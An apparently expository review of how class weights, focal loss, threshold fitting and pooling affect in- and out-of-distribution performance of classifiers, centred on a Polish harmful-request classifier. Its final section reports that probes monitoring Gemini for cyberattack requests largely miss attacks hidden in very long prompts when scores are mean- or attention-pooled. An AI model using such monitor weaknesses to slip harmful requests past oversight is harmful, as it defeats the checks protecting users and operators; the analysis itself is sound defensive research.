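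The evidence against mean pooling is somewhat stronger. Its macro gap is 0.093, and its micro F1, a much steadier score on this set, also fell. Górski and colleagues stress that the baseline significantly beats Sójka's micro F1 of 0.903 (p = 0.011) while the mean-pooling model does not (p = 0.218). But both tests compare a model with Sójka rather than with the other model, and two models can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing much. Micro F1 is also a weak measure of competence here, because a rule that gives every request the single label "crime" scores 0.910.

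Nor is the reversed order strong evidence by itself. Three models can come in six orders, so an exact reversal happens one time in six by chance. The same study contains another trio in which the two scores rise together. Górski and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on counts of words and character sequences and set the thresholds for all three models on ID data:

| Model | Validation macro F1 (ID) | OOD macro F1 |
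|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on text counts | 0.717 | 0.393 |
| Logistic regression on text counts | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Baseline (HerBERT) | 0.911 | 0.496 |

The in-distribution differences here are 15 and 4 points, rather than fractions of a point. The pattern fits the inheritance claim, but three models are too few to be strong evidence for or against it.

The baseline also had an advantage over its two variants because the authors, as they acknowledge, chose it partly for its performance on Gadzi Język. When a model is chosen for a high score, part of that score is usually luck, so both OOD gaps are probably too large.

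The last uncertainty is how much the results depend on the random seed. *Baszta* uses a fixed seed and reports no repeated runs, so each row of its comparison is one model. Using the same seed for all three recipes does not remove this uncertainty, because a new loss or pooling operator changes the course of training from the first update. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. ID accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On OOD sentence pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy was fairly stable on most of their other OOD categories, but even their ID range of 1.2 points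 is over four times the largest ID gain in *Baszta*.

Two recent papers suggest that the problem is common. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that, for three classification tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of seed far exceeds the average difference between methods. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the variation from sampling test items. The interval of 0.493 to 0.797 covers only the variation from sampling test items.

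### Thresholds fitted without safe text

Every request in Gadzi Język is harmful, and 97% of them concern crime. This makes the set unsuitable for choosing thresholds. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) help explain why in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. They prove that if a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. If the classifier cannot tell the classes apart at all, flagging everything maximises F1.

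Flagging all 520 requests as crime gives 505 hits and 15 false alarms, an F1 of 0.985. To maximize F1, a calibrated model should therefore leave a request unflagged only if the probability of crime is below about 49%, and few requests in such a set fall below that. Three of the models in *Baszta* have a crime F1 of exactly 0.985, the same as flagging everything.

The baseline's raw probabilities for these requests were low, so the fitting procedure had to use a very low cutoff. It chose a crime temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025, which together flag any text whose raw probability of crime is above about one in seven million. A typical safe text has a raw probability of about 4%. Górski and colleagues confirm that these settings, which produced the 0.699, flag all safe text as crime.

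They then refitted the same model's temperatures and thresholds on ID data that included safe text. The false-alarm rate on safe text dropped to 5.5%, and OOD macro F1 on all 520 requests fell from 0.700 to 0.496. Refitting these settings without retraining therefore changed the OOD score almost five times as much as the class weights did. The paper gives no OOD scores for the two variants at these usable settings, so it is unclear whether the reversed order holds there.

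Dividing the scores for one category by a temperature leaves their order unchanged, so a threshold alone can separate the examples in any way that a temperature and a threshold can together. Yet adding temperatures to the scoring raised the baseline's OOD macro F1 by 0.096, from 0.603 to 0.699, which is slightly more than the gap for mean pooling. A coarse threshold search is a plausible explanation, since all the published thresholds are multiples of 0.025 and a search in steps of that size could never reach a threshold of one in seven million.

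Sójka's own history contains a similar reversal. Wróbel and colleagues found that its first version overreacted to crime-related text, and they corrected the calibration of the crime threshold. For the smaller of their two models, macro F1 on ID data rose from 0.747 to 0.770, while F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.817 to 0.712. A more cautious crime threshold is bound to cost hits on a set that is almost all crime. (They say that the threshold was the only difference, but the quality of the ranking also changed, which a threshold cannot affect.)

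### Focal loss and low OOD probabilities

Górski and colleagues blame the low raw probabilities on focal loss. In one of their earlier models, the average probability given to true positives fell from 0.83 on ID data to 0.19 on OOD data for crime, from 0.78 to 0.21 for sexual content and from 0.81 to 0.27 for self-harm. The model still ranked positives above negatives well for sexual content and self-harm, with an AUC (the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative) of 0.93 and 0.94, but the AUC for crime was only 0.72. They think focal loss with a high γ suppresses uncertain predictions on unfamiliar text, and that class weights bring back a problem they had reduced by choosing a low γ.

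This seems to contradict Mukhoti and colleagues, who found that focal loss improves calibration. They show that it encourages less certain predictions, which corrects the usual overconfidence of neural networks. Górski and colleagues reply that this benefit applies to ID data, and that reducing confidence does harm when a model is already underconfident after a shift. Underconfidence is plausible given other work. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) treats it as a known weakness of focal loss, and *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the loss can produce both underconfident and overconfident classifiers.

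But this effect does not seem to explain the drop to 0.19. For a yes-or-no label and γ = 1.5, the prediction with the lowest expected focal loss is about 0.73 when the true probability is 0.90, and about 0.27 when it is 0.10. The loss pulls predictions towards 0.5 from both sides, so it should not by itself move the prediction for a probable crime below 0.5. Sójka, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, has a similar problem on the same set, with a crime F1 of 0.587 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.946 at a fitted one. A simpler explanation may be that both models saw too few harmful commands in training.

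### Four other benchmarks

Górski and colleagues also tested the baseline and the class-weighted model on four public Polish datasets, with thresholds fitted on ID data. They had not used these datasets to choose the baseline, and all four include negative examples. They removed any text that also occurred in the training pool.

| Dataset | Texts | Baseline F1 (95% interval) | F1 with class weights |
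|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 851 | 0.671 (0.606 to 0.735) | 0.687 |
| BAN-PL (posts removed by moderators) | 23,539 | 0.667 (0.661 to 0.673) | 0.663 |
| HateCheck-PL (test cases for hate detectors) | 3,815 | 0.644 (none given) | 0.613 |
| PolyGuard-PL (harmful prompts) | 1,725 | 0.562 (0.531 to 0.591) | 0.511 |

Class weights helped on KLEJ CBD, made almost no difference on BAN-PL, and hurt on PolyGuard-PL and Gadzi Język. The gain on KLEJ CBD is well within the baseline's interval, while the PolyGuard-PL score falls below it. The pattern also fits the authors' thesis better than they point out, since KLEJ CBD and BAN-PL come from collections that also supplied training texts, while the other two datasets had no texts in the training pool. With four datasets and one run per recipe, this pattern is only suggestive, but it depends less on the choice of baseline than the Gadzi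 Język result does.

The authors are more sceptical in one place, calling their configurations "within noise of each other" on these datasets. The third configuration in that comparison averages the baseline with the class-weighted model. They write that mean pooling is "worse throughout", but their tables include no results for it on the four datasets, so the evidence against it comes only from Gadzi Język.

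### The larger effect of training data

The training pool included 1,294 synthetic commands, about 5% of the total, which the developers had generated in the style of Gadzi Język. When they trained without these texts, OOD macro F1 fell 16 points, from 0.633 to 0.472, compared with losses of 4 points for class weights and 9 for mean pooling. This result also comes from single runs on the same 520 requests, but its size makes it more credible than the other two.

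The developers knew the style of the test set and wrote training texts to match it, a limitation they acknowledge. This brings the test set closer to being in-distribution, so the result does not mean that synthetic data makes a classifier robust in general. The rise in crime F1 from 0.675 to 0.985 after they added 340 synthetic crime requests also overstates the gain, because a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985. Leaving out only the synthetic crime texts lowered macro F1 by a more modest 4.6 points.

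Górski and colleagues argue that data matters far more than hyperparameters, citing a difference of only 0.4 points OOD among three early models. That figure appears to be the spread of the models' validation scores (0.896 to 0.900). Two of the three differ by 3.4 points OOD (0.569 and 0.603).

The study supports the selection claim in a limited form. Validation scores within 0.3 points of each other did not predict which recipe would do best on harmful commands, so a developer who needs good performance on those commands has to test for it, with safe commands mixed in. The evidence for a trade-off is much weaker. Establishing one would take several runs of each recipe and, as the authors recommend, a second OOD set that was not used to choose the baseline.

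## Experiments on class-weighted losses

The class-weight result in *Baszta* comes from one training run per recipe. The general effect of class weights is better understood, because it follows directly from the loss when a model estimates probabilities well.

### How weights change the predicted odds

Suppose every positive example has weight w₁ and every negative example has weight w₀. The weighted cross-entropy over n examples is

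$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[w_1\,y_i\log p_i+w_0\,(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of "positive". Now take all inputs of one kind, and let η be the share of them that are positive. Their average loss is −w₁η log p − w₀(1 − η) log(1 − p), which is lowest where w₁η/p = w₀(1 − η)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

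So the weights multiply the true odds by their ratio, r = w₁/w₀, and the prediction exceeds 0.5 whenever η exceeds 1/(1 + r).

If 5% of the training examples are positive, inverse-frequency weights are 1/0.05 = 20 for positives and 1/0.95 = 1.05 for negatives, a ratio of 19. An input with a 5% chance of being positive then gets a prediction of 50%, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags everything with a true probability above 5%. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system with a similar imbalance, a 4.4% event rate and a weight of about 22 on events. The paper rejects oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but the weight has the same effect, so without a later correction a true risk of 4.4% comes out as roughly 50%.

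Whether the lower cut-off is right depends on how common the classes are in use. Under label shift, the correct odds on new data are the training odds multiplied by (q₁/p₁)/(q₀/p₀), where p and q are the class frequencies in training and in use. If the classes are balanced in use, this factor is (0.5/0.05)/(0.5/0.95) = 19, which equals the ratio of the weights. If positives make up only 1%, the factor is 0.19, and the weighted model's odds are 99 times too high. The most accurate rule would then flag only inputs with a probability above 84% of being positive under the training distribution, while the weighted model still flags everything above 5%.

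To put accuracies on this, suppose the model sees one measurement, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. Training data with 5% positives lead to these accuracies at a cut-off of 0.5:

| Positives in use | Unweighted model | Weighted model (ratio 19) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5% (ID) | 96.0% | 84.1% | 96.0% |
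| 1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 99.0% |

Class weighting lowers in-distribution accuracy by 12 points. It raises accuracy by 18 points if the classes are balanced in deployment, but lowers it by 15 points if positives become rarer. The weighted and unweighted models rank all inputs identically, so changing the classification threshold of either model can make its predictions match the other's.

The choice of ID score also matters. On balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, the weighted model scores 84.1% and the unweighted one 65.6%. Both figures are the same in every row of the table because accuracy within a class does not depend on how common the class is. If weights raise balanced accuracy on ID data and lower it on OOD data, label shift alone cannot be the reason, and the examples within a class must differ between the two datasets. Label shift alone can reverse which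 model has the higher macro F1, because precision depends on class frequencies.

### Resampling and logit adjustment

A developer can also change the data. Repeating every positive example 19 times gives the same total loss as a weight of 19. Undersampling reaches the same ratio by keeping one negative in 19. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that reweighting by class always amounts to a label shift, since it leaves the distribution within each class unchanged. SMOTE, a popular method, does change the distribution within the positive class, because it creates artificial positives by interpolating between neighbouring real ones.

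Logit adjustment makes the correction through the model's scores. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) sets out the identity behind it, which in the notation used here is

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

In the example above, the developer trains without weights and then adds log 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds of "positive". *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) states the usual assumptions, which are label shift and target data in which all classes are equally common. The second is optional because the formula works with any target frequencies. As *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes, the formula also needs the training frequencies. A language model used without training on the task has none, so the paper substitutes the model's average prediction on development examples.

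A practical advantage of logit adjustment is that the same trained model can be used as class frequencies change, provided someone can estimate the new frequencies. This works because the likelihood ratio p(x|positive)/p(x|negative) is independent of class frequencies, a classical result that *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) builds on.

In theory, weighting the loss and adjusting the scores have the same optimum. In practice they can give different results, because adjusting the scores corrects the decision boundary at inference, while weighting the loss changes the course of training (*Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning*, 2026). *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compared training with weights against training without them and applying the weights afterwards, with five runs of each. Applying the weights afterwards did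 better even on the weighted loss, which only the weighted training had minimised. Its worst run beat the best run of weighted training in nearly every application, and it cut the loss by 7% on average for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. These results are on ordinary test data, but they remove one reason for putting the weights into training.

### Networks that fit every training example

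The formula for the odds assumes that η lies strictly between 0 and 1. A large network can fit every training label perfectly, and its predicted probability for each training input is then 0 or 1. Multiplying odds of zero or infinity by 19 leaves them unchanged, so the weights might stop having an effect.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested class weighting on networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images of each. They varied the ratio of the class weights from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and repeated each setting with nine random initialisations. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs followed the weights. With enough training, it no longer did, either on test images of cats and dogs or on images from the other eight CIFAR-10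 classes. The result on the other eight classes shows that the models had similar decision boundaries far from the training data, but it does not measure out-of-distribution accuracy, because a picture of a ship has no correct label in this task.

The models also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in initialisation. The first figure is inflated because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine initialisations for each weighting. Even so, varying the weight ratio over a 65,536-fold range had little effect on the models' predictions.

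A one-dimensional example explains why. Suppose the nearest positive example is at x = 1, the nearest negative is at x = −1, and the model's score is θ(x − b), so its boundary is at b. With an exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy, and a weight ratio of r, these two examples contribute

$$r\,e^{-\theta(1-b)}+e^{-\theta(1+b)}$$

which is lowest at b = −log r/(2θ). For r = 256, the boundary is at −0.55 when θ = 5, close to the negative example. When θ = 50, it is at −0.055, almost halfway between the two. Once all examples are on the correct side, gradient descent keeps increasing θ, because larger scores always lower the loss. The boundary therefore drifts to the midpoint whatever the weights are. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of both classes.

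Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general version for linear models on data that a linear boundary can separate. After t steps, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

Here γ* is the largest possible margin, M limits the size of the weights, and the middle term measures how far the weights w are from p*, a weighting concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change the speed of convergence but not the limit. But log t grows slowly, so halving the bound reached at 100 steps takes 10,000 steps. If no linear boundary separates the data, part of the solution depends on the weights even in the limit. The conditions for neural networks are stricter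 and, for example, exclude bias terms.

In practice, training often ends before class weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, which normally takes three or four epochs, but the predictions of the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Class weights therefore probably still have most of their effect in a text classifier fine-tuned in the usual way, as in *Baszta*.

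Regularisation matters for the same reason. An L2 penalty on large weights stops θ from growing, which keeps the boundary off centre. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty of 0.001 restored some of the effect of class weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit θ and did not restore the effect. The effect also survived 1,000 epochs in a residual network with batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network) but vanished when they removed the batch normalisation. They could not explain why. Their practical objection to L2 is that the strength of a class correction then depends on a penalty that developers choose for other reasons.

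They also simulated a label shift by giving one class more weight in both the training loss and the test accuracy. Weighting helped early on, but the benefit faded with further training, so a developer who trains longer to improve in-distribution accuracy could lose accuracy on the shifted data. When they removed part of one class from the training set, the networks favoured the other class, and weighting did not correct this. Unlike weighting, removing examples can change which ones lie nearest the decision boundary.

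Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of this with three seeds per setting. With balanced classes, the differently weighted models converged after about 230 epochs, and L2 again restored some of the effect. When one class had 4 to 16 times as many examples as the other, the weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2, although Vo tried only one penalty strength. Developers most often use class weights for imbalanced data like this.

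Vo's covariate-shift experiment is less useful. The task was to tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks) while the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks changed. Validation accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without weights, and for a model trained without any shift. Models at chance level cannot show whether weighting works, so this result does not support Vo's conclusion that the gain from weighting is negligible. Telling animals from vehicles is normally easy on these images, so such low accuracy suggests a fault in the set-up.

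### Weights for subgroups

Class weights cannot remove a shortcut that links the class to something else, such as the background of a photograph. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most waterbirds in the training images appear over water and most landbirds over land. Balancing the four combinations of bird and background removes that link, but balancing only the two classes does not.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind in 2020, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss, it minimises the highest average loss of any group:

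$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

During training, group DRO keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needed strong regularisation or early stopping in large networks, because once a network fits every training example, no group has a high training loss. Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that balancing the groups, by resampling or fixed weights, could compete with such methods.

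Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tabulate results for group DRO and ordinary training (ERM):

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 97.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 47.7% | 94.9% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
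| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.6% | 92.1% | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 3.4% | 12.9% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

On the first three datasets, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 10 to 42 points and lowers average accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The gains are larger than the losses mainly because the minority groups are small. If they make up 5% of the data, a 28-point gain for them adds only 1.4 points to the average, and a 1.5-point loss for everyone else cancels it. On Colored MNIST, both scores rise. ERM's average there is 12.9%, far below chance for two classes, so colour must indicate the wrong class on most test images. The average on this dataset is therefore also an OOD score.

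Fixed group weights did nearly as well as group DRO in some cases. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 87.6% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA for fixed weights, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The gap was larger (69.6% against 77.7%) on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On CivilComments, fixed weights were ahead by 2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

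The loss in average accuracy seems avoidable. Jo and colleagues compare several methods, including one that retrains only the last layer of the network. On Waterbirds, it has a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% and an average of 97.0%, which is about the same as ERM's. On CelebA, another method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 85.0% and an average of 95.2%, both better than ERM. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) also reports gains on both measures for Learning from Failure, a method that gives more weight to examples a biased model gets wrong. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 64.9% for ERM, and its average was 91.9%, compared with 90.7%. ERM's average is much lower here than in the table above, probably because the test data mix the groups more evenly. If so, the average is not an ID score, and the gain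 is weaker evidence about a trade-off.

Weighting the loss by group also requires group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by detecting examples that probably conflict with the shortcut. On Waterbirds, rebalancing the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered majority-group accuracy by one to two points, even though the method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have. These results come from a single run on one dataset.

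Wrong labels are a more serious problem. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, and with 30% flipped it was 52.2%. Mislabelled examples have high losses, so a method that gives more weight to high losses emphasizes them. Their own method ignores the loss and compares training examples with a small, correctly labelled reference set. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.3% with 30% of labels flipped, but this advantage depends on the reference set, which also has group labels.

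Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on a population made up entirely of the worst group, so it measures robustness to an extreme change in the mix of known groups. Every group in these tests has some training examples, and all but the rarest have plenty. The results do not show that group weights help on data from a hospital or platform missing from the training data.

### Focal loss and calibration

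Focal loss also changes how much each example counts, but by difficulty and not by class, and it pulls predictions towards 0.5.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss improves calibration, and *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) helps explain why. It shows that focal loss is equivalent to a step that raises the model's confidence followed by a proper loss, one whose optimum is the true probability. The model's outputs before that step are therefore underconfident on the training data. This partly cancels the overconfidence that networks usually show on new data, where they are less accurate.

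This explanation implies that if accuracy drops further on shifted data while confidence stays high, the opposite of what happened with the harmful commands in *Baszta*, more underconfidence from the loss should help. But the size of the correction depends on γ and may not match the gap between confidence and accuracy on a particular task. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) found that focal loss gave worse calibration than an uncorrected baseline on one variant of CIFAR-100, and that its effect varied with the network architecture.

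In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including changes of hospital scanner, staining protocol and location. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with three alternatives that discourage certainty: focal loss, label smoothing (which replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower value) and entropy regularisation (which rewards spread-out predictions). Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best raw probabilities under shift. Once the researchers corrected the probabilities after training, they no longer needed a special training loss.

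They also found a trade-off in calibration rather than accuracy, in which better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ID data. For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on ID data and 75% of the time on OOD data, with an average confidence of 90% on both. Lowering its average confidence to 75% on both would match its OOD accuracy but make it underconfident on ID data. A model that lowered its confidence only on unfamiliar inputs could avoid this conflict. In their experiments, averaging several models (ensembling) improved calibration on both kinds of data.

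### Class weights in recent applications

Few recent experiments change only the class weights and report the same metric on both ID and OOD data. The closest are in medicine, and most of those resample the data instead of weighting the classes. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) asked developers of published risk models to retrain them with balanced classes and no other changes. Across ten datasets with over 600,000 patients, balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01. It raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, if an outcome affects 5% of patients, predicting 5% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0475.

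The odds formula predicts both results, because multiplying all odds by the same factor preserves the ranking and inflates every risk. The rarest outcome in the datasets is low blood sugar, which occurs in 1.85% of cases, and balancing the classes multiplies its odds by 53.

The same pattern holds on external data. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of 1,566 prediction models from four health databases, with external validation. Random over- and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks. The review also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the risk estimates. None of the 71 empirical studies it collects reports a calibration measure, so this problem has been easy to overlook. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, a paper on breast cancer,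 oversampling harmed calibration more than loss weights did, and neither improved overall performance.

In tests on in-distribution data, the effect of class-weighted losses depends on the strength of the weights and on the metric. *PLANTEUR* (2026) is a benchmark for mapping crops from satellite images, scored by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over classes. Inverse-frequency weights lowered every model's mIoU by between 4.0 and 8.8 points. Weights based on the square root of the frequency had mixed effects, with gains of up to 2.5 points. In *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026), square-root weights on another mapping task lowered overall accuracy by less than 1% but raised balanced accuracy by 14% and mIoU by 9%.

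The earlier example with one measurement shows the same pattern. With 5% positives, mean overlap is 0.62 without weights, 0.52 with a weight ratio of 19, and 0.64 with the square root of that ratio. The ratio of 19 leads to more positives being found, but also to so many false alarms that overlap falls for both classes. In *Deep Learning for Wound Tissue Segmentation* (2025), by contrast, class weights changed the best scores on two datasets by less than half a point.

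Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) report a broader null result in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*. They trained a network on 14 tabular datasets, several with a marked shift between training and test data, and ran each method 15 times. Fixed example weights did worse on average than ordinary training on 12 of the 14 datasets, usually by very little. Their own method, which adapts the weights during training, did better on all 14, but often by less than the variation between runs. Several of the tasks predict a number and so have no classes. Each dataset also has only one score, so the comparison cannot show whether ID and OOD performance diverged.

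*Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images* (2025) gives the clearest recent comparison of ID and OOD scores. It weights domains (sources of data) in addition to using focal loss to train a model to recognise abnormal cell division in tissue images. Domain weights raised balanced accuracy from 0.928 to 0.934 in cross-validation and from 0.887 to 0.905 on a preliminary test set. On a third dataset, AMi-Br, it stayed at 0.847. The authors suggest that this dataset differs from the training domains in a way that reweighting those domains cannot correct. *FOSSIL* (2025) claims gains for adaptive weights on an external set of skin images, but that set is small and the methods' scores are close.

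Weights are therefore useful when the shift changes how common known classes or groups are, and the developer has some idea of the new mix. For classes, adjusting the scores after training achieves the same thing with less computation. For subgroups linked to a shortcut, the weights have to be applied during training, and the gains are large. When the rare class becomes rarer still, balancing weights lower accuracy and make predicted risks too high. When the examples within a class change, as they do in a new hospital or a new style of writing, class weights don't target the change. Experiments on such shifts mostly show no clear effect, and the drops in performance in *Baszta* are too uncertain to show that weights regularly do harm.

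## Experiments on pooling operators

The pooling operator determines how much each part of an input counts. In *Baszta*, switching to mean pooling came with a slightly higher ID score and a lower OOD score. Stronger evidence that pooling affects robustness comes from experiments on a different kind of shift, in which models are trained on short inputs and tested on long ones.

### Pooling vectors and pooling scores

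An encoder turns an input of n tokens into n vectors h₁, ..., hₙ, each with d numbers. A classifier that gives one answer for the whole input needs a single vector z. Four operators produce it without learning anything:

$$z_{\text{start}}=h_1,\qquad z_{\text{last}}=h_n,\qquad z_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n h_j,\qquad (z_{\max})_k=\max_j h_{jk}$$

The *Baszta* baseline uses start-token pooling, usually called CLS pooling. This suits models like BERT, in which every token's vector can depend on the whole text. In models like GPT, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so developers use the last token instead. Max pooling takes the largest value in each of the d vector dimensions, and these values can come from different tokens.

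Attention pooling is a weighted average with learned weights. Training fits a query vector q, and tokens whose vectors align with q count for more:

$$z_{\text{att}}=\sum_{j=1}^n a_j h_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^n\exp(q^\top h_i)}$$

If q is zero, this is mean pooling. If one token aligns with q far better than the rest, the result is close to that token's vector.

A classifier can also score every token first, with sⱼ = wᵀhⱼ, and then pool the scores. If the classifier is linear, the order doesn't affect mean or attention pooling, because the score of an average, weighted or not, is the average of the scores. The order does affect max pooling. Suppose an input has two tokens with vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), and w = (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so their maximum is 3. The position-by-position maximum of the vectors is (3, 3), which scores 0. Two experiments on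 "max pooling" may therefore be testing different operators.

Pooling scores is common in probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors that a language model computes internally. The language model stays unchanged, so a probe adds little computation.

### Why length matters

Suppose a harmful text contains ten tokens that score +5, all its other tokens score −0.2, and the system raises an alarm when the pooled score is above zero. In the attention row below, each token that scores +5 has 20 times the weight of each token that scores −0.2.

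| | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, mean | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| Harmful text, attention | +3.39 | −0.10 |
| Harmful text, max | +5 | +5 |
| False-alarm rate of max on harmless text | 1% | 63% |

The mean falls below zero once the text is longer than 260 tokens. Attention weights delay this until about 5,000 tokens but don't prevent it, because the combined weight of the other tokens keeps growing. The maximum stays at +5 at any length.

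The last row shows the drawback of taking the maximum. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above zero, a text of n such tokens causes a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which rises with n. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% for a text of 10,000 tokens, the chance per token would have to be about one in a million.

A compromise is to average the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest average. If the ten relevant tokens are next to each other, the result is still +5. A lone harmless token would have to score above +1.8 to lift its window over the threshold, and many isolated errors therefore no longer matter.

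At 100 tokens, all of these operators detect the harmful text. A developer who validated only on texts this short would have no reason to expect mean pooling to fail.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

This failure occurs in a real monitoring system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Google's language model Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their 3,175 training prompts were short attacks, short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. To test the probes on long prompts, they inserted other harmful requests into prompts filled with code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

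They trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and set its threshold using validation data. Every test set differs from the training data, but the short attacks are close to it.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
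| Linear, moving average then max | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, max in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Max, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes have the same training procedure and differ only in how they pool scores in use. The second keeps a running average, in which each new token counts for half, and takes its highest value. This change cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% and raised false alarms on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. Replacing attention with a maximum after training had a similar effect. Both results match the worked example. (One passage of the paper describes the attention probe as raising too many alarms on long inputs,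 but its results show no false alarms there and a great many misses.)

The other comparisons change more than the pooling. The attention and max probes also pass each token vector through a small neural network and add up the results of several heads, which are parallel copies of the pooling step with their own learned weights. In a max probe, each head contributes its own maximum, which tends to grow with prompt length. The version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82.1% of long prompts, compared with 7.8% for a version with the default number of heads. Results for max probes varied widely between seeds, so the number of heads may not explain the whole gap.

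Scores on short attacks do little to predict how well a probe detects long ones. All seven probes miss between 8.4% and 13.7% of short attacks, but they miss anywhere from 0% to 99.1% of long attacks. This supports the selection claim, since a developer would have to test long prompts to find out which probes work on them.

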